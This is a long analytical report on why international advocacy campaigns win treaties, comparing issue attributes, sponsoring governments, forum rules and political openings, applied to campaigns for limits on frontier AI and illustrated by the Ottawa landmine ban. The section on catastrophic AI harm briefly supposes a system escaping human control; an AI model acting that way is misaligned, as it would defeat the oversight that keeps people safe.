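# Why international campaigns succeed: the issue, the sponsoring government or the political moment, and what this means for limits on frontier AI

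## Explanations that look at the issue itself

An international campaign is an effort by groups in several countries to change what governments do, usually through a new binding rule. Political scientists began to study these campaigns seriously in the 1990s, when some got further than most observers expected of private citizens with little money. The campaigns for a ban on landmines and for an International Criminal Court both led to treaties without the superpowers. Other causes, some with far more supporters, took decades to achieve much less.

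If two campaigns work equally hard and with equal skill but only one gets a treaty, the difference may lie in issue attributes, the features of the problem itself: whom it harms, how visibly, and who does the harm. Rival explanations are that a government sponsored the successful cause or that the political moment was favourable.

Why international campaigns succeed matters to anyone who wants limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Limits are rules that forbid, cap or delay the development or release of certain systems. Duties to test a system, or to report or disclose facts about it, are not limits, because a developer can comply and still develop and release the system.

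A norm is a shared expectation about how states (or firms or armies) ought to behave, whether or not a treaty makes it law. A transnational advocacy campaign is a set of coordinated tactics that groups in different countries use to establish a norm or make governments respect one. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of seven books on transnational activism, distinguishes these campaigns from looser cross-border contacts and from mass protest. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) still do much of the work, but Hall, Reiners and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Transnational Advocacy*, also count private law firms, online petition organisations and groups with illiberal aims among today's campaigners.

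### Bodily harm, legal equality and a short line to the culprit

The standard version of the attribute explanation comes from two American political scientists, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. Their book *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) describes networks of activists who share principles and who give citizens a voice in international politics that they would otherwise lack. In a passage that Price quotes, Keck and Sikkink argue that issues of "bodily harm to vulnerable individuals, and legal equality of opportunity" appear most prominently in successful campaigns because these issues connect with beliefs and experiences that people share across cultures. Bob (2009), in *New human rights issues understanding their contentious rise*, takes another feature from the same book, a short and clear causal chain between the perpetrator and the violation.

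The argument is that a network of activists usually has little to trade or threaten with, so it has to persuade strangers, many of them in places with different politics and religion. It therefore does best with problems where strangers need little persuading.

Bodily harm meets that condition because everyone has a body. People can understand a photograph of an amputated leg without a translation or a theory of justice. The victim's vulnerability also makes it harder to reply that the victim accepted the risk or could have fought back, which people readily say of a soldier but much less readily of a child.

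Campaigns for legal equality of opportunity persuade differently, because their evidence is often the text of a law that gives one group a right and withholds it from another. Most governments already profess equality in some form, so campaigners can hold them to their own words, and the remedy is plainly to change the law. The words "legal" and "of opportunity" matter because people agree most easily on formal equality before the law. Bob points out that racial equality stays contested once someone asks whether it requires affirmative action or equal results.

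A longer causal chain between an act and an injury makes blame harder to assign, because each step gives the accused someone or something else to blame. Torture involves an officer and a prisoner, whereas hunger may involve a drought, a debt, a trade rule and a corrupt ministry, and a listener who accepts that each played a part still may not know whom to write to. In a hypothetical case, an audience that finds each of five independent links 80 per cent believable should find the whole chain only about 33 per cent believable. Length also weakens shaming, one of the main things a network can do to a government, because shaming requires an identifiable party with a reputation to lose.

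### Taking up an issue and winning the campaign

The statement that these issues appear most prominently in successful campaigns contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that organisations are more likely to take up an issue that has these attributes. The second is that, among the issues organisations do take up, those with these attributes are more likely to result in a rule.

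Bob's four-phase model distinguishes the adoption of a claim from the making of a treaty. In the first phase, a group recasts an old grievance as a claim of right. In the second, it tries to get a "gatekeeper" to adopt the claim. Bob's gatekeepers are chiefly a handful of large organisations, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, whose endorsement certifies a cause as worth international attention. In the third phase, which includes any treaty, states accept or reject the new norm. In the fourth, they put it into practice at home.

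Someone who studies only winning campaigns can easily mistake an effect on adoption for an effect on success. For example, if gatekeepers adopted 100 issues, 80 of which involved bodily harm, and half the campaigns won regardless of subject, 40 of the 50 winners would involve bodily harm. Yet bodily harm would not have helped any of them win. To test whether an attribute affects success, researchers also need to study losing campaigns, and to test whether it affects adoption, they need to study issues that nobody took up.

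There is some reason to expect the attributes to matter more for adoption. In a 2001 statement that Bob quotes, Human Rights Watch said its choice of work depends partly on the severity of abuses and "the susceptibility of abusive forces to outside influence". These criteria resemble bodily harm and the short causal chain, since judging susceptibility requires somebody to have identified the abusive forces. The list also includes access to the country and a balance across political divides, which have nothing to do with the harm itself. Activists seem to become less persuasive later on. Price finds that expert activists often have the most influence before negotiation starts, and he cites a study of Amnesty International in which governments increasingly excluded such groups as talks reached their crucial phases. At that point states are also weighing what they would give up under the rule,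 which a moving photograph does not change.

### Attributes that campaigners make

Some of these attributes are facts that an observer could write down before a campaign begins. A landmine takes off a leg whether or not anyone campaigns against it. But who counts as the culprit, and how long the causal chain appears, depend partly on framing, which means presenting a problem so that an audience sees a particular victim, wrongdoer and remedy.

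"Disappearances" are a good example. Price reports that the practice had no name until Amnesty International treated it as a category of its own. It seems a poor issue for a campaign, because the arrest was secret, there was no body, and the government denied everything. Once the category existed, the person's absence became the evidence, and the causal chain linking the harm to the state became short. Campaigners also choose which victims the public sees. Bob notes that an NGO or a government sometimes formulates the claim first and then looks for people who exemplify it.

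Existing norms help in a similar way, because campaigners can attach a new demand to an accepted principle, which Price calls "grafting". Norms against extrajudicial killing emerged quickly once the issue was on the international agenda, because the underlying human rights standards were already settled. Campaigners still have to attempt the graft, and they can do so only if earlier history has produced a suitable principle.

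This makes it hard to predict which campaigns will succeed. Price raises the same problem with a related explanation, that norms succeed where they match the culture of the target country. Activists change cultures, so the match that supposedly explains their success is partly a product of their activism. His example is a scholar who argued in March 1999 that German culture would make the country highly resistant to meaningful change in immigrants' access to citizenship. Germany made such changes that May. Issue attributes present the same difficulty. If a skilled campaign can shorten a causal chain, an observer who finds a short chain after the victory cannot tell whether it was short before the campaign began. A prediction requires measuring the attribute before campaigners frame the issue, when it may not look promising.

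Opponents also frame issues, and Bob describes them stealing a campaign's language and giving it new meanings. He raises the possibility that frames persuade hardly anyone and instead rally people who were already sympathetic. Opposing groups can be large. Hall and colleagues put the membership of CitizenGo, a conservative petition organisation that copied the methods of progressive ones, at 18 million.

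Framing does not explain everything, because no frame can make a tariff schedule as shocking as an amputation. The theory is defensible only in a modest form, that some problems need much less work than others before a distant audience cares. It will be better at comparing issues in similar settings than at predicting the result of any single campaign.

### Bob's objection

Clifford Bob argues that research on campaigns has mostly started too late in the process. The typical study followed people who appealed to rights that everyone already recognised, against a state, over death, torture or discrimination, in cases with a short causal chain. Bob thinks it is logically prior to ask how a group establishes a new claim, why some groups fail to do so, and why others succeed when they do.

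The attribute theory is weakest at explaining when organisations take up an issue. Bob's leading case is the Dalits, formerly called Untouchables, who number about 160 million in India and another 90 million elsewhere in South Asia and in the diaspora. Discrimination against them seems to be the kind of issue the equality attribute should favour, yet the large human rights organisations long neglected their cause. Female genital mutilation is clearly bodily harm to vulnerable people, but Amnesty International hesitated for a long time before it opened a campaign. The cutting injured girls just as badly before that decision as after it, so the harm alone cannot explain why Amnesty acted when it did.

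Bob's explanation is political. A gatekeeper asks whether a claim fits its existing mission, culture, tactics and organisation. Its managers, who guard its long-term interests, may overrule the field staff who know the victims. Later, opponents mobilise, and the outcome depends on resources and power as much as on the claim's merits.

The attribute theory is best defended as a claim about which issues are more likely to produce successful campaigns, not about when those campaigns succeed. On that reading, the Dalit case is a puzzle for the theory but does not refute it. Bob's own material also supports a role for the attributes, since Human Rights Watch's criteria for choosing issues include some of them. The attributes even partly explain Amnesty's hesitation over female genital cutting. The person who does the cutting is usually a private individual, so a government is linked to the harm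 less directly, through its failure to prevent it.

Price had earlier given a less convincing reply to the complaint that scholars study only admirable campaigns that won. He answered that Keck and Sikkink, among others, had also looked at failures, and that sceptics should produce the hard cases. This is reasonable if the question is whether activism ever matters. It does not help a theory about which issues win, because such a theory needs evidence from failed campaigns. Price himself sees some merit in the criticism when he discusses whether weak early norms tend to grow stronger.

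Bob says he is proposing a framework and has not tried to prove it. His objection therefore does not rule out the attribute theory as a claim about odds, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Catastrophic AI harm

Many people who want limits on frontier AI fear disasters that have mostly not happened, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone kill a very large number of people. By Keck and Sikkink's criteria, this is close to the worst kind of issue for a campaign.

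The bodily harm from frontier AI would be enormous, but it lies in the future, so campaigners have no victims to photograph or call to testify. Because everyone is a potential victim, it is hard to show that anyone in particular is vulnerable. Legal equality offers little help in arguing for limits on development. It applies to problems such as software that treats job applicants unfairly, which a duty to test or disclose may address without such limits.

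The causal chain from developing an AI system to people dying is long. A company trains a system and releases it or loses control of it, a user or the system does something dangerous, the defences fail, and people die. A different party could be blamed at each step, and the campaigner has to accuse a developer of something it has not yet done. Experts also disagree about how likely the whole sequence is. This disagreement is especially damaging because a campaign without victims has to rely on experts, and Price observes that experts tend to lose influence when they no longer seem objective.

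So the theory predicts slow adoption by the established gatekeepers and poor odds of a treaty. It also predicts that rules against present and personal harms, such as sexual images of a real person made without consent, will come well before any cap on AI development, and that the odds of a cap will jump after a disaster that people can trace to one company. Slow adoption may matter less than it once did. Hall and colleagues cite research which finds that more niche organisations than generalist ones are forming today, and a specialist group founded to campaign on AI can start without waiting for Amnesty International to adopt the issue.

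Framing can partly overcome an issue's disadvantages. Campaigners can present small incidents as warnings of large ones, or tie their demand to the accepted idea that a manufacturer must show a dangerous product to be safe before selling it. The risk is that the resulting rule will cover only the problem used to win support. For example, a campaign that wins sympathy by highlighting the harm from fake images may get a law that deals only with fake images.

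Matthew Evangelista's book on the Cold War, which Price judges the most convincing of the seven he reviews, provides a serious counterexample. Evangelista credits a transnational movement of scientists with influencing Soviet policy on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces. The scientists wanted to prevent a nuclear war that had not happened, and they gained a hearing through their expertise and access to leaders. The parallel with frontier AI is imperfect, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what nuclear weapons did to people, and the open question was whether a war would come. With frontier AI, experts dispute both how likely a catastrophe is and what form it would take.

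A binding cap on frontier AI, agreed before any such disaster, would be strong evidence against the attribute explanation. Continued failure to agree on a cap would be weaker evidence for that explanation, because a campaign might also fail for lack of a sponsoring government or a political opening.

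## Explanations that look at sponsoring governments, forums and political openings

Only governments can conclude a treaty, so a campaign that wants one has to win some of them over, whatever the issue. In *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, a study of six disarmament campaigns, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019) consider why campaigners take up some issues and not others. Besides the attributes of the issue, they discuss three rival explanations: the wider political environment, partnerships between NGOs and sympathetic states, and the power of large gatekeeper organisations. They add a fourth, that professional campaigners move between organisations and pick new issues that suit their expertise. They also observe that Canada fronted the landmine campaign, Norway supported the one against cluster munitions and Britain the one on arms transfers, while the campaign against "killer robots" began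 in 2013 with no state sponsor. That last case suggests that a campaign can start without a sponsor, but it doesn't show whether one can win without a sponsor.

Scholars often treat a partnership with a state as a way into negotiations, which conflates having a sponsor with having a favorable forum. A government may push hard for a rule in a forum where any other state can block it, and a voting rule that makes adoption easy doesn't help if nobody proposes a text.

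### What a sponsoring government can do

A state champion is a government that puts its own diplomatic effort into obtaining a specific international rule. It says what rule it wants, convenes talks, recruits other states and agrees to be bound by the rule. A government that only votes for a rule that others have negotiated is a supporter.

Bolton and Nash (2010), in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, describe a division of labour in the campaign against cluster munitions. The NGOs did field research, supplied technical expertise, lobbied, and mobilised the public and the press. The states represented the coalition in negotiations, gave money and offered diplomatic support. NGOs cannot do some of the states' work. An NGO can hold a conference, but delegates with authority to commit their countries will come only if a government invites them. NGOs help to draft texts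 in some international bodies, but they need a state to table the text formally and vote for it. A foreign minister can also raise the matter privately with a counterpart, who may want something in return.

Campaigners in Argentina needed a government ministry to get their idea into a treaty. The Grandmothers of the Plaza de Mayo look for children whom the military regime of 1976–83 took from parents it had "disappeared", and they wanted a legal basis for establishing who those children were. *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink, 2005) recounts how they persuaded Argentina's foreign ministry to press for a "right to identity" in the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The ministry succeeded, and diplomats informally call articles 7 and 8 the "Argentine articles". The Grandmothers then relied on those articles in Argentine courts, where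 judges could order blood tests over the adoptive parents' objections.

Much of this literature is about middle powers. Bolton and Nash use the term for medium-sized, wealthy states. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, writes of "systemically important, second-tier powers", a description that does not require wealth. The term is now popular, and Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, discusses a January 2026 speech at Davos in which the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged democratic middle powers to work together against the disintegration of the world order. In this report, a middle power is a state with diplomatic weight but without the military or technological strength of the United States or China. A champion of a rule can also be a superpower or a very small state.

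Bolton and Nash think that because middle powers cannot force anyone to sign, their coalitions do better when they reframe the debate, publicise credible data and shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to keep a weapon. A champion usually works with a core group, a small set of governments that helps it steer the negotiation (Canada had a core group of eight states on landmines). Bolton and Nash add that NGOs contribute most when the people directly affected drive the campaign and when the NGOs keep some independence from the governments that fund them. The first condition connects the champion explanation to issue attributes, because a sponsor may get less help from NGOs when there are no survivors to lead the campaign, as with AI catastrophes.

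Bolton and Nash studied a campaign that won, but sponsored efforts can also fail, even when the sponsor is a superpower. In the late 1970s the Carter administration proposed international talks to restrict the volume of arms sales to particular regions. In *Changing History?*, a chapter on humanitarian arms control, Erickson explains that European arms producers would not take part until the superpowers accepted restrictions. American and Soviet interests clashed, American officials disagreed among themselves, and the talks fell apart as the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The administration had also adopted human rights criteria for its own arms exports but kept setting them aside for other security interests, which cannot have helped the talks.

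### From one government to many

In 1998, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed that a norm spreads beyond its first sponsors in three stages, which they called the norm life cycle. In the first, norm emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" with strong views about proper conduct try to persuade a critical mass of states. They need an organisation to work from, such as an NGO founded for the purpose or a standing body like the World Bank. The second stage, the norm cascade, begins at a tipping point, after which states adopt the norm quickly and with much less pressure from their own citizens. States do this because other states praise or criticise them, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm and comply more or less automatically.

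Women's suffrage fits this pattern. Only twenty countries gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and none did so without strong pressure from a domestic suffrage movement. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, even where nobody at home was pressing for it.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm. A third was about twenty states in 1930 and would be about 64 of today's 193 UN members. If they are right, a champion matters most before the threshold, when each new adherent must be persuaded individually. But the figure is a tentative generalisation from few cases. Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict where it will, and an observer can identify a tipping point with confidence only after the cascade.

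It also matters which states adopt the norm. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that has never made or used a weapon is not critical to a ban on that weapon in this sense. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing. France and Britain were essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. A cascade needs some critical states but not all of them, and the landmine ban spread without the United States. Limits on frontier AI cannot achieve their purpose without the United States and China, because the leading developers are there. If sixty-four other governments endorsed a cap, they might establish a norm, but the systems it was meant to limit would still be under development.

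### The choice of forum

Forum choice is the decision about where to negotiate, which also determines the membership, voting rule and deadline. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision.

Suppose 100 states are discussing a ban on some weapon. Eighty want it, 19 have doubts but would not block it, and one objects. Under a consensus rule, the objector can block the treaty alone. Under a two-thirds rule, adoption takes 67 votes, so the 80 supporters can pass the ban even if all 19 doubters join the objector. Blocking it would take 34 states.

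The voting rule also affects what the supporters write. Under consensus, they have to draft a text that the least willing state will accept, and any state that cares about one clause can hold up the rest. Under a two-thirds rule, they can adopt a treaty over the objections of up to 33 governments, but those governments can stay outside it because a treaty binds only the states that join.

The supporters might instead hold their own conference, open only to governments already committed to a ban. The 80 could then agree on a strong text quickly, but the treaty would have fewer members and might lack the ones that matter most. If the objector and the 19 doubters own 90 per cent of the weapons, the treaty would cover only the remaining 10 per cent. Any wider effect would depend on outsiders joining later or becoming embarrassed to use the weapon. The doubters would also have missed negotiations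 in which the others might have persuaded them.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets humanitarian criteria for exporting conventional weapons, shows how much the voting rule can matter. As Erickson recounts, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption by consensus in March 2013. The sponsors then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and adopted it in April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The issue, the sponsors and the political moment barely changed between March and April, so the change of voting rule is the clearest explanation for the different result.

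That isolates only the final step, however, because negotiating by consensus had already weakened the text that the April vote rescued. The sponsors had waited until late 2009 for American support, and they accepted a consensus rule because the United States insisted on it. They thought a treaty without the United States or Russia, the largest exporters, would lack legitimacy and effect. In return for American participation, they left transfers to non-state groups out of the treaty and gave governments wide discretion in applying its criteria. The treaty also has no means of enforcement.

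The way delegates usually argue in a forum can matter as much as its voting rule. Meetings of the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus. According to a study that Erickson quotes, a hypothetical lawful use of a weapon had been enough to argue against prohibiting it in debates there.

Canada took the landmine talks out of the UN forum, and Norway later did the same with cluster munitions. Critics complain that such "coalitions of the willing" undermine multilateralism. The Broker's *Bottom up arms control* replies that coalitions can strengthen global governance if they work from the bottom up, and cites the 155 states that had joined the landmine treaty by the time it was published. This is a fair answer where outsiders later join, but a much weaker one where the owners of the weapon never do.

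### Political openings

The third explanation is timing. A political opportunity structure is the set of political conditions that affect a campaign's chances but are outside its control, such as access, allies and divisions among the powerful.

The concept of political opportunity comes from research on protest within countries. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) traces its first explicit use to Peter Eisinger, who asked in 1973 why some American cities had extensive riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Eisinger found that riots were most likely where city government was partly open and partly closed, because very open cities gave people ordinary ways to seek redress and very closed ones repressed or discouraged protest. Charles Tilly extended the argument to whole countries and to changes over time. Doug McAdam then used it to explain the American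 civil rights movement. He pointed to changes such as the collapse of the southern cotton economy, black migration to northern cities and a decline in lynchings, which made organising less dangerous and black voters more valuable.

McAdam later listed four components: how open the political system is, how stable elite alignments are, whether the movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress it. Kriesi notes that only one element of a similar list by Sidney Tarrow concerns institutions, while the rest concern how power is distributed among the people and groups involved. An election or a split in a ruling party can change that distribution overnight, whereas constitutions seldom change so quickly, so it makes sense to speak of openings that come and go.

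Sikkink extended the idea to international institutions and concentrated on access. Some UN bodies let NGOs speak and submit papers, while the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund had no such provisions when she wrote in 2005. She judges that international institutions were considerably more open in the 1990s than in the 1960s. Combining access at home with access abroad gives four typical patterns.

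| Access at home | Access abroad | What activists tend to do | Sikkink's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Little activism, with few chances of success | Abortion rights in Latin America |
| Closed | Open | A "boomerang": find foreign allies who press the government from outside | Chileans seeking justice for abuses under Pinochet |
| Open | Closed | Defend domestic gains against international bodies | Opponents of the World Trade Organization |
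| Open | Open | Work mainly at home and keep foreign allies in reserve | Argentine human rights groups after the dictatorship |

Activists can move from one row to another. In 1970 a UN resolution allowed the UN to receive complaints about gross human rights violations in particular countries. NGOs and friendly states then pushed for further procedures, each of which gave activists another way to work through the UN. Sikkink therefore sees opportunities as something activists help create as well as notice.

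In arms control, the most important political opening was the end of the Cold War. Erickson argues that the superpowers had kept the agenda on nuclear risk, and that uncertainty about threats and leadership in the early 1990s gave smaller states and NGOs room to try other approaches. That room narrowed again after the attacks of September 2001. The history of cluster munitions supports her argument about timing. Seven states led by Sweden proposed a ban in 1974, but only thirteen states supported it by 1976, and there was no treaty until 2008. Cluster bombs were just as indiscriminate in 1974, so the nature of the weapon cannot explain the delay by itself.

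But more than the balance of power had changed by 2008. Many more countries had the weapon, wars in Kosovo, Chechnya and Lebanon had shown its effects, and campaigners had the landmine treaty to copy. Erickson herself does not think the end of the Cold War was enough, because someone still had to use the opening.

### An explanation that can absorb any cause

Political opportunity is a weak explanation when almost anything can count as one. Goodwin and Jasper (1999) argue in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* that if the term covers everything that affects people's chance to act together, then movements need opportunities by definition. If it covers only a short list, such as McAdam's, it fails to explain many actual movements, and researchers add to the list. They cite a study of the American movement for peace in Central America that counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region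 among the movement's opportunities, even though the movement was protesting against his policy there.

Scholars who use the concept of political opportunity share the worry. Gamson and Meyer (1996), in *Framing political opportunity*, warned that it was becoming a "sponge" for every aspect of a movement's surroundings, and Meyer and Minkoff (2004) complained that researchers kept adding new tasks to it. Ramos (2008), in *Opportunity for Whom?*, notes that some studies find more mobilisation when opportunities open and others when they close. A researcher who knows that a movement grew can therefore credit political opportunity whether it opened or closed. Meyer reports that relatively few studies have tested the theory against alternatives and that their results are mixed.

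Sikkink tries to answer a related criticism, that some movements do much better than others in the same country and so under the same structure. She replies that a country may be open on one issue and closed on another. This is plausible, and she ties it to things researchers can check, such as an amnesty law that closes the courts to victims. But her answer makes the sponge problem worse if a researcher assigns each issue its own structure only after seeing which campaigns won. Researchers can avoid this by naming the opening in advance, or at least by identifying it from evidence other than the campaign's success.

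The concept of political opportunity can also include the other two explanations. McAdam's list includes "elite allies", and a sponsoring government is about as influential an ally as an international campaign can have. A forum that lets a majority decide is a form of access. On the usual definition, the champion and the forum are therefore both parts of the opportunity structure, and someone who credits Canada with the landmine treaty is already giving a political opportunity explanation. This makes it impossible to compare the explanations, though it may be a reasonable way to speak. A comparison has to count the champion and the forum separately and keep "opening" for conditions that neither campaigners nor the champion created, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union or a change of government in an opposing state.

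### A working test for a champion

"Champion" also needs a strict definition, because governments like to describe themselves as leaders. The following five-part test is original to this report and draws on the literature above.

1. The government names a specific rule, saying what states or companies would have to stop doing or delay. A call for "responsible" conduct does not pass.
2. It convenes a process with a date, by which governments are to meet or finish a text.
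3. It assembles a core group and commits resources, meaning officials, money and ministers' time.
4. It accepts the rule at home, through law or binding policy, without waiting for everyone else. Some small states did this with cluster munitions, banning them domestically as an example to others.
5. It persists when powerful states object. It may compromise on wording, as the lead states on the Arms Trade Treaty did, but it goes on working for the rule.

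A government has to meet all five parts to count as a champion. One that meets two or three may still be a useful host, funder or supporter. The Carter administration had a proposal and convened talks, but its conduct at home fits the fourth part poorly.

The list leaves out winning because including it would make champions successful by definition. Observers can identify the first four parts before the campaign's outcome is known, and the fifth as soon as a powerful state says no.

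The fourth part of the test is easier for some governments than for others. A country with no frontier AI developer could ban the training of certain systems and give up almost nothing. It would pass, but its ban would do less to persuade other governments than the same ban by a country that has a developer. Passing the test therefore shows that a government is trying, but not how much influence it has.

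### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations are hard to separate because favourable conditions tend to arrive together. Three kinds of comparison help.

One way to test these explanations is to follow the same issue through a change of sponsor or forum. If issue attributes decide the outcome, a new sponsor or voting rule should make little difference. If sponsors or forums decide it, a stalled campaign should recover when one of them changes. The Arms Trade Treaty votes of March and April 2013 support the forum explanation, at least for the last step. The two attempts to restrict cluster munitions are harder to interpret, because the sponsor, the forum and the political moment had all changed between 1976 and 2008.

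Another test is to follow the same sponsor across different issues. If success depends on a capable foreign ministry, that ministry's record should be similar on easy and hard subjects. If its record varies with the subject, the attributes of the issue or the strength of the opposition must also affect the outcome. Norway is the obvious candidate because it led on cluster munitions and stepped back on nuclear weapons. But stepping back is different from trying and failing, so we may learn more from the comparison about when governments agree to be sponsors than about what sponsors can achieve.

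The hardest possibility is that governments choose issues for their attributes. A minister who wants a diplomatic success will prefer a cause that already looks winnable. Suppose sponsorship makes no difference, and that 60 per cent of 50 campaigns on easy issues win, against 10 per cent of 50 campaigns on hard ones. If governments sponsor 40 of the easy campaigns and 10 of the hard ones, 25 of the 50 sponsored campaigns will win, against 10 of the 50 unsponsored. Sponsorship will seem to raise the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, but only because governments sponsored more of the easy campaigns.

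Comparing sponsored and unsponsored campaigns on equally easy issues would expose the illusion, because 60 per cent would win in both groups. The order of events also helps, since a sponsor that joined a campaign already gaining ground deserves less credit than one that joined a stalled campaign. Ministry records or interviews may show why a sponsor joined.

Even if governments tend to choose promising issues, their sponsorship may still matter. Visible bodily harm might help a campaign mainly by attracting a government, which then does the work that produces the treaty. In that case both explanations are right, and a hard issue with a determined sponsor should do nearly as well as an easy one. If the issue's attributes also affect success directly, the hard issue should still do worse. The informative cases are those where a government takes up an unpromising issue or a promising issue finds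 no government.

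## Landmines: Canada takes the talks out of the UN forum

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes near it, and may do so long after the war has ended. Steensen (2014), in *Norwegian People's Aid*, a history of a charity that clears mines, puts the number of people killed or maimed in the mid-1990s at 26,000 a year, 80 per cent of them civilians. In May 1996 a UN conference restricted mines without banning them. Nineteen months later, in December 1997, more than 120 governments signed a complete ban in Ottawa. The mines and the people they injured were much the same throughout, but by the second negotiation Canada was sponsoring the cause and had moved the talks out of the UN forum.

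### The review of the UN convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helped to prepare it, as Maresca and Maslen recount in *The Banning of Anti-Personnel Landmines*. Under its original Protocol II, armies could not direct mines at civilians, but governments could keep making, selling and storing them. Delegates met in Vienna in 1995 to strengthen the protocol, deadlocked under the CCW's consensus rule, and tried again in 1996.

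The amended protocol of 3 May 1996 improved on the old one. *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, a summer 1997 article by Wurst, notes that the rules now covered civil wars and that governments would eventually have to give up "dumb" mines. They could keep laying "smart" mines, which have a mechanism to destroy or deactivate themselves. The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to explode on contact with a person, so a government could claim that a mine had another main purpose. One American campaigner complained that Britain had relabelled one of its models "a runway denial mine".

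Wurst says that only four states at the review backed language calling for a comprehensive ban, but Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, count more than 40 that already supported one by the time the review closed. Wurst's figure may date from early in the talks. Delegations may also have seen little point in pressing for a text that any mine producer could block. If so, the consensus rule concealed support for a ban as well as obstructing it.

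The weaker text's one real advantage was that Russia, China and Pakistan, which would not accept a ban, accepted its terms, including its limits on exports.

### From an invitation to a draft treaty

As the review closed, the Canadian delegation announced that Canada would host a meeting of governments that wanted to go further. Steensen says twenty states would have counted as a success. Seventy-four came to Ottawa that October, and 48 of them agreed to a declaration calling for a ban as soon as possible, according to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

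Maslen and Herby, who took part in the later negotiations for the ICRC, recall that this surprised the governments in the room. Only about 50 governments had publicly supported a worldwide ban, and most observers thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement available. *The Ottawa Process: Key Lessons for NGOs* reports that many delegates criticised the deadline. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that grew to more than 1,000 NGOs, backed Axworthy at once, as did the president of the ICRC and the UN secretary-general.

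Within weeks Austria circulated a draft treaty that prohibited the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. In December 1996 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, sponsored by the United States, that urged states to "pursue vigorously" a binding ban. There were no votes against and ten abstentions. The resolution was easy to support because voting for it did not commit a state to Canada's deadline or forum.

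Each later meeting drew more governments than the last until the formal negotiation, where only states that had endorsed the aim could be full participants. Most of the numbers below come from Maslen and Herby. Counts for Brussels range from 153 to 156, and Maslen and Herby give 121 signatures in December, while most other sources give 122.

| Date | Place | Governments present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
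| 3–5 October 1996 | Ottawa | 50 participants, 24 observers | Declaration for a ban; Axworthy's invitation |
| 12–14 February 1997 | Vienna | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| 24–25 April 1997 | Bonn | 121 | Continued disagreement over verification |
| 24–27 June 1997 | Brussels | About 155 | 97 states sign a declaration sending Austria's third draft to Oslo |
| 1–18 September 1997 | Oslo | 90 participants, 32 observers | Adoption of the treaty |
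| 3–4 December 1997 | Ottawa | More than 120 | 122 signatures |

A core group of states steered the process. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's own account, *Adoption of the Convention*, lists ten members: Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Membership was loose, and other accounts give different numbers.

The core group disagreed about how to verify compliance. Germany wanted a serious verification system of the kind usual in disarmament treaties. Mexico opposed verification, partly on legal principle and partly because it thought checking was impractical. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged governments not to let the dispute delay the ban. The governments settled on annual reports by each treaty member and fact-finding missions that a majority of members could send.

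A Western negotiator told Wurst that a looser system might be enough, because a country that secretly laid a few hundred mines would add little to a crisis caused by many millions, whereas one secret nuclear test would badly damage a test ban. A landmine ban can also do some good without every producer, since each country that stops laying mines spares people where it would have laid them. Limits on frontier AI may not work this way. If the fear is that one system could cause a catastrophe, a single developer outside the rule could be enough to cause it.

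### The Oslo talks and the American requests

Meanwhile the United States and Russia argued that the talks belonged in the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked body in Geneva with 61 members and a consensus rule. Ralph Earle, a senior American official, made a serious case for this in July 1997. He told the conference that a treaty made there would take longer but would reach the countries that mattered, because its members included the main producers and exporters. But the conference could not agree on an agenda that year. In June it appointed an Australian ambassador to consult members about whether to hold talks, but only because the Syrian delegate left the room while the others decided.

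This gives a better comparison than the CCW review does, because the two forums dealt with the same weapon in the same year. The Ottawa process produced a treaty, while the forum in Geneva could barely discuss one. The comparison is imperfect, though. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) cites sources close to Canada who said that Canada was happy to see no agreement in Geneva until it had its own treaty. The Ottawa process had also brought together the governments that already wanted a ban.

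Norway, which hosted the final negotiation, proposed rules that let delegates settle a question by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. Only governments that had endorsed the Brussels declaration could vote. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never held a vote. He and his helpers could judge where the majority stood and move on.

The two-thirds rule also made the ban harder to weaken. Under consensus at the CCW, a minority could preserve the status quo, which let armies keep their mines. In Oslo the starting point was Austria's draft of the ban, and any change to it needed two-thirds support, so 31 of the 90 participating states could block an exception. African states made up about a third of the participants and refused to weaken the text. They included some of the most heavily mined countries, such as Angola and Mozambique.

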